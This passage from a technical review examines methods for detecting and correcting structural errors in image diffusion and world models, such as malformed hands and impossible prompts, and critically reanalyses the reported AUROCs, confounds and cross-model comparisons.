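Detecting the type of prompt has little practical value, because the developer already has the prompt. A language model could detect the contradiction in "a penguin flying high in the sky" before the sampler starts. The useful task is to distinguish a malformed flying penguin from a well-drawn one. The published prompts also differ in style and setting, so the ratio might partly separate illustrations from photographs or deserts from rivers.

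Human labels would help, but only if researchers compare pictures from the same prompt. Suppose 60 percent of OOD pictures and 5 percent of ordinary ones fail, and a score separates the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.816 but is unrelated to failure within each kind. Comparing all the failed pictures with all the good ones would still give an AUROC of about 0.70. The score would look like a moderately good failure detector only because failures are more common under OOD prompts.

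*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* has a better design in this respect. Independent annotators labelled 128 generated hands as correct or malformed. All came from one model trained on hand images, so neither prompts nor subjects differed between the groups.

Researchers should also hold visual detail constant. They could match each failed picture with a good one from the same prompt that has nearly the same amount of fine detail, and count how often the failed picture has the higher score. If it does in half the pairs, the score adds nothing to a simple Laplacian filter on the finished image. Matching is better than dividing the score by a measure of detail, because the ratio can predict failure through its denominator alone.

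A working detector needs a cutoff, which AUROC does not test, and choosing that cutoff on the test images makes the detector look better than it is. With nine pairs of prompts, researchers could choose the cutoff and the direction of the score on eight pairs, test them on the ninth, and repeat until every pair has served as the test. The variation between those nine results would also be a better guide to performance on new prompts than a standard error that treats 1,000 images as independent.

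Even if accuracy did not drop on new prompts, a measure with an AUROC of 0.816 would make many errors. If the scores for ordinary and OOD images form two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary images catches only about 35 percent of OOD ones. In a batch of 10,000 images with 100 OOD images, it would correctly flag about 35 and wrongly flag 495.

### Removing a confound in world models

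Research on world models includes an attempt to remove a confound. A world model uses recent video frames and an agent's actions to predict the frames the agent will see next. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation and arcade games. The model compresses each frame into a latent and generates the next latent by flow matching, much as Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates a picture. Its errors include redrawing a maze with the wrong walls and making a ball teleport back into play.

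Hansen and Wang tested three warning signs, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- **Tokenizer residual.** The program decodes the predicted latent into a frame, encodes the frame again, and measures how far the result is from the original latent. A scene unlike the training data tends to come back changed.
- **Flow instability.** During denoising, the model repeatedly estimates the finished latent. This signal measures how much the estimate moves from step to step in the second half of the process.
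- **Inter-seed variance.** The program generates the same next latent from several different noise arrays and measures how much the results vary.

All three signals also rose when a lot was moving in the scene, so the researchers divided each one by m, the typical change in the latent from one moment to the next. For 9,000 unseen 24-frame sequences, they compared the adjusted signals with how much the model's predictions beat a baseline that repeats the last frame. The Spearman correlation was about −0.8 for each signal, so higher values went with worse predictions relative to the baseline.

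They also calculated AUROCs for two kinds of failure. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them between examples raised the prediction error by less than about 10 percent. They counted a scene as divergent if the prediction was no better than repeating the last frame.

| Signal | Actions ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual, divided by m | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by m | 0.868 | 0.939 |
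| Inter-seed variance, divided by m | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, unadjusted | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion, m, alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

Dividing by m clearly improved the flow instability signal. But for divergent scenes, motion alone did better than the adjusted tokenizer residual and almost as well as the other two signals. This contradicts Hansen and Wang's statement that their signals consistently beat the motion baseline, although the signals have a clearer advantage for ignored actions.

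The definition of divergence may explain why motion does so well. When almost nothing moves, repeating the last frame gives a nearly perfect prediction that is hard for even a good model to beat. Dividing by m, the motion value, also raises the warning signal in these same low-motion tasks. A task with a residual of 0.2 would score 2 if its motion value were 0.1, but only 0.2 if it were 1. Some of the adjusted signals' success may therefore come from the denominator, which is also a concern with LC/PHFE.

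The adjustment is also coarse. In the analysis of recorded data, m is an average for the whole task, so dividing by it cannot change the ranking of moments within that task. If a robot arm is motionless for one second and swings the next, the swing can still raise the signal. The AUROCs are also per-task figures, so they measure how well the signals identify tasks that the model handles badly, rather than individual bad frames.

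In a more practical experiment, the researchers collected 50 new sequences for each of ten tasks the model had never seen, choosing actions where the adjusted tokenizer residual was predicted to be highest. After further training on data that included these sequences, the model reached an average planning score of 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.228 with data from random actions and 0.362 with data from expert policies or human players. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.325 and 0.228 suggests that the residual still helps to locate situations the model has not learned well.

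### How many runs one score takes

With 20 random directions and five neighbouring points, computing one LC value for the whole sampler takes 126 complete runs. If generating an image takes five seconds, scoring it takes ten and a half minutes when the runs happen one after another. Guidance doubles the network evaluations per step in models that compute predictions both with and without the prompt, which raises the total for a 50-step sampler from 6,300 to 12,600.

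Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is too slow for real-time use. Measuring only the decoder would take much less computation but would omit the sampler's sensitivity.

LC requires most of the runs. LS and PHFE need no neighbouring points, so both can be computed from the first 21. If either works about as well as the ratio, dropping LC reduces the detector from 126 runs to 21. A user could also use the 126 runs to generate new pictures and choose the best one, so a fair evaluation should include that alternative.

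Most of Hansen and Wang's signals need less compute. An image generator could compute both flow instability, which uses estimates the sampler already makes, and the tokenizer residual, which adds one pass through the decoder and one through the encoder. Inter-seed variance is less suitable for image generators, because a prompt for a flying penguin allows many different good pictures, whereas recent frames and an action often largely determine the next frame.

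## Do structural errors such as extra fingers leave a geometric trace?

Generated hands are a cleaner test than flying penguins because anyone can count fingers and a model trained only on hands needs no prompt. In such models, malformed hands differ geometrically from correct ones, and a correction based on that difference removes more than two thirds of the malformed hands. The signal is much weaker for faces and animals, and no study in this line of work has tested it on a large text-to-image transformer.

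### Samples that fall between modes

This line of research began when Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on single numbers drawn from three tight clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the gaps between them held no training data. Yet some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell in those gaps. The researchers call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a region of dense data. It became rarer with more training data and with more denoising steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the widened gap between the second and third clusters.

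The cause seems to be that neural networks learn smooth functions. Suppose a number has only a little noise left on it. If it is below 1.5, the clean value is almost certainly near 1, and if it is above 1.5, near 2. The ideal prediction therefore jumps at 1.5, but the network learns a steep ramp, so a number close to 1.5 gets a prediction close to 1.5 and can end up in the gap between 1 and 2. Replacing the network with the exact score eliminated the interpolated samples, which is strong evidence for this explanation in the toy setting.

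They then trained a model on small pictures that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5 percent of the generated pictures had two of the same shape. The researchers looked for the interpolation inside the U-Net, because a picture with two squares isn't a blend of pixels. In a two-dimensional map of the U-Net's bottleneck activations, pictures with two squares lay between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom. Such maps can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with numbers.

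Finally, Aithal and colleagues trained a U-Net on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and it generated some hands with six to eight fingers. They see the extra finger as equivalent to the second square. That is plausible, but they did not show that six-fingered hands lie between clusters of normal ones.

### A prediction that will not settle

On the steep ramp, a small change in the noisy image greatly changes the model's prediction of the finished image, so the prediction should keep changing when predictions for other images have settled. This suggests a warning sign similar to Hansen and Wang's flow instability. Aithal and colleagues measure the prediction's variance over a chosen range of steps. For example, predictions of 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.7 have a variance of 0.0125, while predictions of 2.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 2.01 have a variance of 0.000025.

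On the toy datasets, a cutoff on this trajectory variance removed 95 or 96 percent of the impossible samples and kept 95 to 98 percent of the others. It separated normal from malformed hands less well. The researchers labelled 88 generated hands as normal and 40 as malformed, and their best cutoff removed 80 percent of the malformed ones while keeping 81 percent of the normal ones. That would leave about 8 malformed hands among 79, reducing the share of malformed hands from 31 percent to 10 percent, but it would also discard 17 normal ones.

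The researchers acknowledge that the filter depends on choosing a good range of steps, which differs between datasets. For single numbers they used the last 15 of 1,000 steps. For the shapes they used steps 850 to 700, counting down from pure noise at 1,000. The malformed hand they show was unstable between steps 900 and 600, when the image was still very noisy.

### From instability to dimension

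Trajectory variance follows one image through time. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* proposes a spatial counterpart, local manifold instability (LMI), which measures how much the finished image varies when the starting noise changes slightly. The program adds small random nudges with standard deviation β to the starting noise x₁, runs the sampler G each time, and adds up the variances of all the output values. For small nudges,

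LMI ≈ β² · Σ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the Jacobian's singular values, its stretching factors. With factors of 3 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, LMI is 0.01 × (9 + 0.25) = 0.0925. Nearly all of it comes from the larger factor. LS adds logarithms instead, so weak directions matter much more to it.

LMI can be high because a picture varies strongly in legitimate ways, such as the angle of the hand, or because the model allows extra kinds of variation, such as a changing number of fingers. The researchers try to isolate the extra variation by estimating local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which a sample can vary while staying on the learned surface.

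Their estimate uses the error of the denoising network. Suppose the training data lie on a line in a plane. As in the dinosaur experiment, the network removes noise that pushes a point off the line but not noise that pushes it along the line. It therefore misses one of the two noise components. Each component has an average squared size of 1, so the average squared error is also 1, which is the dimension of the line. For data on a flat surface in three-dimensional space, the error would be 2. In general, at low noise,

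LID ≈ average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

where ε is the noise added to the image and ε_θ is the network's prediction of it. The researchers average over 32 draws of noise. This takes 32 evaluations of the network, whereas LMI with 32 nudges requires 32 complete runs of the sampler.

The formula is exact only if the network makes no other errors. Any additional error raises the estimate, so a high value may mean that the surface has extra dimensions at this point or that the network denoises this picture badly. The name suggests the geometric reading, but reconstruction error is also an old measure for detecting anomalies. Strictly, the outputs of an ideal deterministic sampler fill their whole space, so the LID estimate counts the directions with substantial variation at the chosen noise level.

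### Hands, faces and animals

The researchers compared the three filters on the 128 labelled hands mentioned earlier, which a U-Net had generated in 40 steps. This comparison used labels from only one of the study's two annotators. All three filters separated malformed hands from correct ones well. LMI did slightly better than trajectory variance, and LID did clearly better than both.

The results on other pictures were much less impressive. The table shows the AUROC of each filter.

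| Pictures | Trajectory variance | LMI | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Simple shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* describes LID as the best filter in almost all cases, but its AUROC is higher than LMI's only on the shapes. LID looks better on average precision, which is the share of flagged images that are malformed, averaged over cutoffs. For animal faces, average precision is 0.22 for LID, 0.16 for LMI and 0.12 for trajectory variance. Guessing would give roughly the failure rate, about 0.07. LID's AUROC on animal faces is only 0.57, so it probably identifies a small group of bad faces quite well and ranks the rest almost at random.

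Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best noise levels using the same labelled images they tested on. The best noise level for LID was 5 percent of the maximum for hands, 0.625 percent for human faces and 37 percent for shapes, so a setting tuned on one dataset could easily fail on another. For animal faces, trajectory variance worked best at 90 to 95 percent of the maximum, where the image has barely begun to form, but the AUROC was only 0.55, so that choice may reflect chance.

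LMI has a similar problem with the size of the nudge. Its best β for the shapes was 5, but that type of model normally starts from noise with a standard deviation of 1. If both numbers use the same units, the nudge was five times as large as the noise, and the singular-value approximation no longer applies.

### Dimension also follows complexity

Hands on a white background may be an unusually favourable case, because LID rises with visual complexity even in images without errors. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLIPD, an LID estimator fast enough for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

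FLIPD uses the way probability density changes with noise. Suppose again that data lie on a line in a plane, and blur them with noise. Halving the standard deviation of the noise squeezes the same probability into a band half as wide, so the density on the line doubles. Around a single isolated point, the density would quadruple. If the data filled the plane evenly, it would not change. In general, with noise of standard deviation e^δ in a space of D dimensions,

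log density ≈ δ · (LID − D) + constant

The slope with respect to δ is −1 for the line, −2 for the isolated point and 0 for the filled plane. Adding D = 2 gives the correct dimensions of 1, 0 and 2. Kamkari and colleagues show how to calculate the slope directly from the learned score and the trace of its Jacobian. This takes 0.2 seconds per image in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, which has 16,384 values here. An earlier estimator took 2.5 hours per image just to gather its measurements.

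They compared FLIPD with each image's PNG file size, the same kind of complexity measure that Serrà and colleagues used. The Spearman correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four sets of small images. They also ranked 1,600 photographs and illustrations, of the kind used to train Stable Diffusion, by LID. Simple pictures had the lowest LID and busy ones the highest, and the ranking seemed to depend more on content and less on colour than a ranking by file size.

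As with LS, a busy background could therefore mask the effect of an extra finger. The effect is easier to detect when every hand has the same white background, because that removes most of the other variation between images. Faces and animals have varied hair, fur and backgrounds, which probably explains part of the drop in AUROC. Comparing malformed and correct faces with similar file sizes would show how much of the drop this variation explains.

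LID also depends on scale. Kamkari and colleagues give the example of a thin doughnut-shaped surface, which is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away. More noise corresponds to a more distant view, because the estimate excludes directions in which the data vary by less than the noise.

Their estimates also changed with the type of network. With fully connected networks, the curve of LID against noise had a clear bend, which they used to choose the noise level automatically. With U-Nets, the same procedure failed to give sensible values, although the rankings remained useful. An LID cutoff calibrated on one architecture therefore may not suit another.

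### Correcting the image during generation

A filter can only discard bad images, but two methods try to prevent them by changing a few denoising steps. These changes also test whether the geometry is related to the error.

*RODS* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2025) looks for places where the sampler's directions are unstable. At each step, it finds a nearby point where the score is especially large and checks how sharply the slope of the score's size changes between that point and the current image. If the change exceeds a threshold, it computes the denoising direction at a risky neighbouring point and applies it to the current image. The risky neighbour is the point where probability falls fastest in one version of the method, and the point where the score grows fastest in the other.

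This check flagged 7 of 8 malformed animal faces and 29 of 40 malformed human faces. It also flagged 165 of 169 malformed hands, but the threshold was very sensitive, so this result is poor evidence that the check distinguishes good hands from bad ones. When failures are common, the researchers recommend correcting every image. The correction reduced the share of malformed hands from 19.4 percent to 14.3 percent without creating new failures. Ordinary sampling with 200 steps instead of 40 reduced it to 16.9 percent, so finer steps alone achieved about half of the improvement.

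Intrinsic Quenching, the method in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, lowers LID directly. Within a short range of steps, it predicts the finished image, estimates its LID from the denoising error, and adds a small push to the noisy image in the direction that reduces that estimate fastest. For hands, the push was 8 percent as large as the model's own update. The method skips images whose LID is already low, which for hands meant below the 40th percentile of ordinary samples.

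Two annotators judged images that each method had generated from the same starting noise. The table gives the percentage they marked as malformed, with 95 percent confidence intervals. For RODS it shows whichever version did better.

| Pictures | Unmodified | RODS | Intrinsic Quenching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3 (24.1–35.1) | 25.8 (20.8–31.5) | 9.0 (6.1–13.1) |
| Human faces | 8.2 (7.0–9.4) | 7.7 (6.6–8.9) | 4.2 (3.4–5.1) |
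| Animal faces | 6.9 (5.9–8.1) | 6.6 (5.6–7.7) | 5.9 (4.9–7.0) |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3 (33.2–41.6) | 41.8 (37.6–46.1) | 10.2 (7.8–13.1) |
| Simple shapes | 25.8 (19.0–34.0) | 28.9 (21.8–37.3) | 9.4 (5.4–15.7) |

The improvement on hands is too large to be chance. The published intervals seem to treat the two annotators' ratings of each hand as independent. If the annotators had always agreed, each method would effectively have only 128 ratings, and the intervals would widen to about 22–38 percent and 5–15 percent, which still don't overlap. The rate for human faces halved. The intervals for animal faces overlap, so the method may not have helped there.

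The annotators did not know the names of the methods, but each method kept the same position on the screen throughout, so an annotator could have noticed that one position usually had the best hands. This is a bigger concern for the ratings of overall quality, where Intrinsic Quenching also did very well on hands, than for the finger counts.

RODS reduced malformed hands by 12 percent in this comparison, against 26 percent in the original study. Two researchers worked on both papers, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers kept the original RODS settings for hands, faces and animals but tuned Intrinsic Quenching for each dataset. In a separate test on a flow-matching U-Net, however, they tuned RODS extensively, and it still only reduced malformed hands from 43.8 percent to 41.4 percent, while Intrinsic Quenching reduced them to 7.8 percent.

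The annotators' standards also differed between the studies. For the same unmodified hand model and 40-step sampler, Tian and colleagues counted 19.4 percent of hands as malformed, while the later annotators counted 29.3 percent. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even though judging whether a hand is malformed seems objective.

### What the intervention establishes

Lowering LID removed most of the malformed hands, so the estimate must be sensitive to something involved in the error. If LID rose alongside failures only because both accompany busy texture, lowering it should have smoothed the texture and left the sixth finger in place. This is much better evidence than an AUROC, which measures only how well LID separates failures from successes.

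The intervention still doesn't prove that extra dimensions cause extra fingers. It could work because it pushes images towards common, well-learned examples, where the network's denoising error is low for whatever reason. The paper's theory predicts this pull towards modes. Without the rule that leaves low-LID images alone, the method squeezed samples from a grid of clusters almost onto the cluster centres. A useful control would push images directly towards higher probability, by the same amount and at the same steps. If that removed as many extra fingers, dimension would add little to the mode-interpolation explanation. Random disturbance is a less likely explanation, because two other correction methods in the study also altered the sampling and left the rate for hands at 29.3 and 29.7 percent.

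A pull towards common examples could also remove unusual but correct hands. Intrinsic Quenching lowered one measure of diversity across all generated hands from 0.15 to 0.13. Among correct hands alone, the value was 0.111 for unmodified sampling and 0.114 for Intrinsic Quenching, which suggests that most of the lost diversity came from malformed hands. But this comparison used fewer than 100 hands per method, and an average could hide the loss of a few rare poses. Earlier work that the researchers cite found unusually low LID in memorised images, so pushing LID down too far might also produce copies of training pictures. Measuring the distance from each corrected hand to its nearest training photograph would test for this copying.

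The theory requires very low noise, but for hands the method acts while the noise has a standard deviation of 2 to 5, in a model whose pixel values run from −1 to 1. On the model's standard schedule, this range covers about four of the 40 steps, near the middle of the process. With that much noise, LID reflects only large changes to the image, not fine texture. A finger that covers 500 pixels and changes each by 1 moves the image by √500, or about 22 units, which is well above the noise, while a change of 0.5 in a single pixel is far below it. The best noise level for the LID filter on hands lies in the same range. Tian and colleagues also found that their instability check mostly triggered in the middle of the process, and the unstable hand in the earlier study was still very noisy. The number of fingers thus seems to be settled midway through generation, so measuring only the finished image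 might miss the instability.

Medical scans provided a test without human raters. The researchers reconstructed brain scans from incomplete X-ray data and used a trained classifier to look for five kinds of bleeding. Its average precision was 0.38 on real scans, 0.27 on ordinary reconstructions, 0.29 with RODS and 0.31 with Intrinsic Quenching. Intrinsic Quenching's gain is modest, and a method that used the true diagnoses for training did no better.

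### Beyond models that draw only hands

Nearly all this evidence comes from small models without text prompts. Aithal and colleagues used fully connected networks for numbers and U-Nets for images, and Tian and colleagues also used U-Nets. The LID paper added the flow-matching U-Net, so the correction at least works for both diffusion and flow models when the architecture is similar.

Their largest test used Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image U-Net. They searched for a prompt that reliably produced malformed hands and settled on a detailed description of an open left hand with a ring against a white background. Three annotators judged 64 images. The share of malformed hands fell from 77.1 percent to 53.1 percent with Intrinsic Quenching and to 67.5 percent with the better version of RODS. The result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of settings tried, but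 it covers only one prompt.

In further examples from Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers could repair individual hands by adjusting the strength and timing of the push, but no single setting worked for all of them. They suspect that a correct hand with a complex background can have the same LID as a malformed hand with a plain one, which fits the link between LID and complexity found by Kamkari and colleagues. An automatic method would need an expected LID for each scene to identify which images to correct.

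The only transformer in the study was PixelDiT, which generates images from class labels. The researchers timed their method on it, and with two noise draws per estimate the time per run rose from 7.9 to 10.3 seconds. They did not report whether PixelDiT drew fewer malformed objects with the method.

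## Does the signal hold across Stable Diffusion 3.5, its Turbo version and FLUX.1?

The correlation between LC and PHFE falls under impossible prompts in all three models that Liang and colleagues tested. The fall is largest in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a little over half as large in the other two. There is only weak evidence that this difference is real, and almost none that architecture causes it. Their study seems to be the only published comparison of these measures across text-to-image architectures.

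### Three models, one direction

The table combines figures from the paper and from Liang and colleagues' conference poster, which gives the FLUX.1 correlations in full.

| Model | Architecture, as labelled | LC with PHFE, ordinary → OOD | Drop | Relative drop | Relative drop, LS with PHFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | MMDiT | 0.413 → 0.083 | 0.330 | 80% | 1.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | MMDiT | 0.342 → 0.156 | 0.186 | 54% | 0.6% |
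| FLUX.1 | Hybrid DiT | 0.448 → 0.269 | 0.179 | 40% | 5.7% |

Under OOD prompts, the correlation drops by 80 percent in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 54 percent in Turbo and 40 percent in FLUX.1. Turbo and FLUX.1 lose almost the same absolute amount, and FLUX.1's percentage is smaller only because its correlation starts higher. FLUX.1 also keeps a clear positive correlation, so Liang and colleagues' term "collapse" fits only Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

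They also report FLUX.1 results for three subjects:

| Subject | LC with PHFE, ordinary → OOD | Relative drop | LS with PHFE, ordinary → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit / rabbit with deer antlers | 0.524 → 0.381 | 27% | 0.670 → 0.664 |
| Fish / fish with legs | 0.540 → 0.334 | 38% | 0.784 → 0.756 |
| Penguin / flying penguin | 0.473 → 0.183 | 61% | 0.737 → 0.699 |

All three subjects show a drop in FLUX.1, but the penguin's is twice the rabbit's. Their relative drops differ by 34 percentage points within this one model, nearly as much as the 40 points between FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. If each prompt supplied 100 images, the rabbit's drop is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, but the average of the three is about three standard errors from zero, which is reasonably good evidence that FLUX.1 shows the effect.

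The finding that replicates may be simpler than wasted curvature: the link between rotation (LC) and stretching (LS) weakens under OOD prompts. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this accounted for about four-fifths of the drop in the correlation between LC and PHFE. In FLUX.1, the correlation between LC and LS falls from 0.612 to 0.395. If LC were related to PHFE only through LS, we could multiply these figures by the correlations between LS and PHFE to get the expected correlation between LC and PHFE. That gives 0.612 × 0.827 = 0.506 under ordinary prompts and 0.395 × 0.780 = 0.308 under OOD prompts. The expected drop of 0.198 is slightly larger than the observed 0.179, so the weaker link between rotation and stretching can account for all of it. After controlling for LS, the correlation between LC and PHFE is about −0.13 under ordinary prompts and −0.07 under OOD prompts. FLUX.1 therefore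 gives no more support than Stable Diffusion 3.5 to the idea that rotation normally encodes detail. Liang and colleagues do not report the correlation between LC and LS for Turbo.

Agreement between the models would also be more reassuring if the prompts were better matched. The published OOD prompts differ from their partners in style and setting, so words like "scientific illustration" could weaken the correlation in every model and produce the same false effect in each. All the results also come from one research group.

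### Is the difference in size real?

Comparing drops directly is awkward because the sampling error of a correlation depends on its value. Fisher's z transformation mostly removes this problem:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For n independent images, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the correlation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, z falls from 0.439 to 0.083, a drop of 0.356. In FLUX.1 it falls from 0.482 to 0.276, a drop of 0.206, which is 0.150 smaller.

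Four correlations contribute to that gap, so its standard error is √(4/(n − 3)). With 500 images per condition, the standard error is 0.090 and the gap is 1.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 900 images, the standard error is 0.067 and the gap is 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in forty. The 900-image calculation is probably closer to the actual design, because the published correlations come from a pool of 900.

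Both calculations treat every image as independent, but images from the same prompt probably resemble each other. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per prompt and ρ is how strongly images from the same prompt resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 100 images per prompt, a ρ of only 0.01 roughly halves the effective sample and shrinks the gap from 2.2 to 1.6 standard errors, and a ρ of 0.05 shrinks it to 0.9. The correction is designed for averages and is only approximate for correlations, but it shows that even a slight resemblance can make the gap unremarkable.

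The results for individual subjects suggest a real difference between the models. The correlation fell by 0.39 to 0.46 for the three subjects tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and by 0.14 to 0.29 for the three tested on FLUX.1. If the models did not differ, a complete separation in either direction would still occur one time in ten. More importantly, the models were tested on different subjects. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was tested on a melting chair, a jelly-like spoon and a cat with human-like eyes, and FLUX.1 on a rabbit, a fish and a penguin. A melting chair may disturb the geometry more than a rabbit that grows antlers.

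This may be easy to check. Liang and colleagues also report isolation scores for the fish and the penguin, apparently from Stable Diffusion 3.5. If they kept the measurements behind those scores, they could calculate the missing correlations and compare both models on the same two subjects.

Turbo's drop in z is 0.199, almost the same as FLUX.1's. The difference between them is less than a tenth of a standard error even with 500 independent images, so these data don't support ranking one above the other.

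Fisher's z also shows a clear fall for LS in FLUX.1, where its correlation with PHFE drops from 0.827 to 0.780 on OOD prompts. A small drop matters more when the correlation is this high, because little variation is unexplained to begin with. Here the unexplained share, 1 − r², rises from 32 to 39 percent. In z the fall is 0.133, about two-thirds of the fall for LC. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, z falls by 0.039 for LS and 0.356 for LC. The claim that OOD prompts affect only LC therefore holds clearly for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and much less clearly for FLUX.1, although LS is still a much better guide to PHFE than LC is in FLUX.1.

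### What else differs between the models

Liang and colleagues say they tested "Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium" and "FLUX.1", but do not specify which FLUX.1 or which Turbo. The table covers the most likely candidates, FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, using information from the developers' documents.

| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | FLUX.1 [dev] |
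|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.5 billion | Distilled from an 8.1-billion model | 12 billion |
| Network | MMDiT-X | MMDiT | Hybrid DiT |
| Training data | Synthetic and filtered public data, in a different mix from Large | Synthetic and filtered public data | No description on the model card |
| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 3's | Stable Diffusion 3's | Its own |
| Distillation | None mentioned | Adversarial | Guidance |
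| Sampling steps | Model default | 4 | 50 in the example code |

Any of these differences could change the correlations. The autoencoder matters because PHFE measures detail after decoding. In Batifol and colleagues' comparison of autoencoders, FLUX.1's scores 1.5 decibels higher than Stable Diffusion 3's, which corresponds to about 29 percent less squared error. The rank correlation would not change if a better decoder raised every image's PHFE by the same factor, but it probably improves finely textured images more than plain ones, which could change the ranks.

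Whether a prompt is OOD depends on the model's training data. One model may have seen hundreds of drawings of rabbits with antlers, which are common in folklore, while another may have seen very few. Stability AI warns that even within the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family, Medium and Large may respond differently to the same prompt because their training data differ.

The sampling settings may also be a cause. To improve structure and anatomy in Medium's images, Stability AI recommends Skip Layer Guidance, which steers the sampler away from the prediction the network makes with some of its layers skipped. Liang and colleagues used "standard inference configurations" but do not mention this option. Using it would probably change how many malformed animals the model draws.

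The number of malformed pictures could explain the size of the drop. According to Liang and colleagues, the geometry stays stable when a model ignores an impossible request and draws something normal. If FLUX.1 drew fewer malformed penguins than Stable Diffusion 3.5, because it drew penguins better or more often left them on the ground, its pooled correlation would fall less even if each malformed penguin had the same geometry in both models. Selecting seeds that produce failures would reduce this problem if Liang and colleagues did it equally strictly for every model, but they give no failure rates.

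Variation in a model's output for a single prompt could also matter. Stability AI says in its announcement of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that it deliberately chose greater variation between seeds to preserve a broad range of knowledge and styles. A correlation across images depends on how much those images vary, so a model that draws more uniform melting chairs could show a different drop for that reason alone.

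FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also differ in several parts of their architecture. *RT-Lynx* reports 19 double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks in FLUX.1, so two-thirds of its blocks use the same weights for text and image. FLUX.1 also encodes positions by rotating the numbers inside attention, whereas Medium adds position values to the image tokens, and Medium has extra attention among image tokens in its early layers. Even if the two networks had the same size, training data and autoencoder, a difference in the signal would not show that the single-stream blocks were responsible.

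### What the Turbo comparison can show

Liang and colleagues describe Turbo as a "controlled, training-level intervention", with the same architecture as the base model but different training. They argue that a statistical artefact would probably not change with the training. With Turbo, the drop shrinks from 80 to 54 percent while the correlation between LS and PHFE hardly changes, which they present as meaningful evidence that decoupling has a causal basis in the model.

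The two Stable Diffusion architectures may not be identical. The only Turbo in Stability AI's announcement is a distilled version of Large, which has more than three times as many parameters as Medium. According to its description page, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo*, Stability AI trained it with adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD), the method that Liang and colleagues name. ADD trains a fast model partly on how well it fools a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. If Liang and colleagues used this Turbo, their two models differ in size, training data and some attention layers as well as in distillation.

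Another candidate is the Turbo model that TensorArt, an outside developer, distilled from Medium itself, which would make the comparison much cleaner. Its description does not mention ADD, so it fits Liang and colleagues' account less well. Distillation can also easily affect structure. TensorArt released one 8-step version to fix what it calls "human and facial breakdown", so two Turbo models distilled from the same base can evidently differ in how often they draw malformed people.

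Whichever model they used, the argument that an artefact would survive retraining unchanged is weak. If LC correlates with PHFE mainly because both vary with LS, anything that changes how the pictures vary in LS will change that correlation. Distillation changes texture, contrast and variety, and a four-step sampler maps noise to images differently from a 50-step one. Running the undistilled model at several step counts would show how much of the change comes from the sampler alone.

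The drop in correlation is 0.144 smaller in Turbo than in Medium, but only about half of that difference is really an improvement. A higher correlation under OOD prompts accounts for 0.073, and a lower correlation under ordinary prompts accounts for the other 0.071. By Liang and colleagues' interpretation, the lower correlation means that Turbo makes less use of curvature when drawing an ordinary chair.

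This undermines one of their proposed applications, monitoring the correlation drop during distillation or fine-tuning as an "architecture-agnostic quality signal". A model in which LC and PHFE were unrelated under every prompt would have a drop of zero and seem to have no problem. Developers would need to track both correlations and compare them with actual failure rates before treating a smaller drop as an improvement.

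A stronger causal test would be to change the geometry and see whether the number of failures changes. The Intrinsic Quenching experiments did this for hands by lowering the estimated dimension and then counting malformed fingers. Liang and colleagues do not report whether Turbo, with its smaller drop, generates fewer broken chairs than the base model.

FLUX.1's smaller absolute drop need not be due to its architecture, because Turbo differed from Medium by nearly as much. The drop was 0.151 smaller for FLUX.1 than for Medium, and 0.144 smaller for Turbo. If the Turbo model was TensorArt's, distillation alone can produce a change nearly as large as the one between model families. If it was Stability AI's, some mixture of distillation, size and data can do so within one family.

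Distillation could explain the whole pattern. FLUX.1 [dev] is also distilled, although its developers distilled guidance rather than reducing the number of steps. The one undistilled model has a drop of 0.33, and the two distilled models have drops of 0.19 and 0.18. With only three models this is a guess, but distillation fits the figures better than architecture does, because the two models labelled MMDiT have quite different drops.

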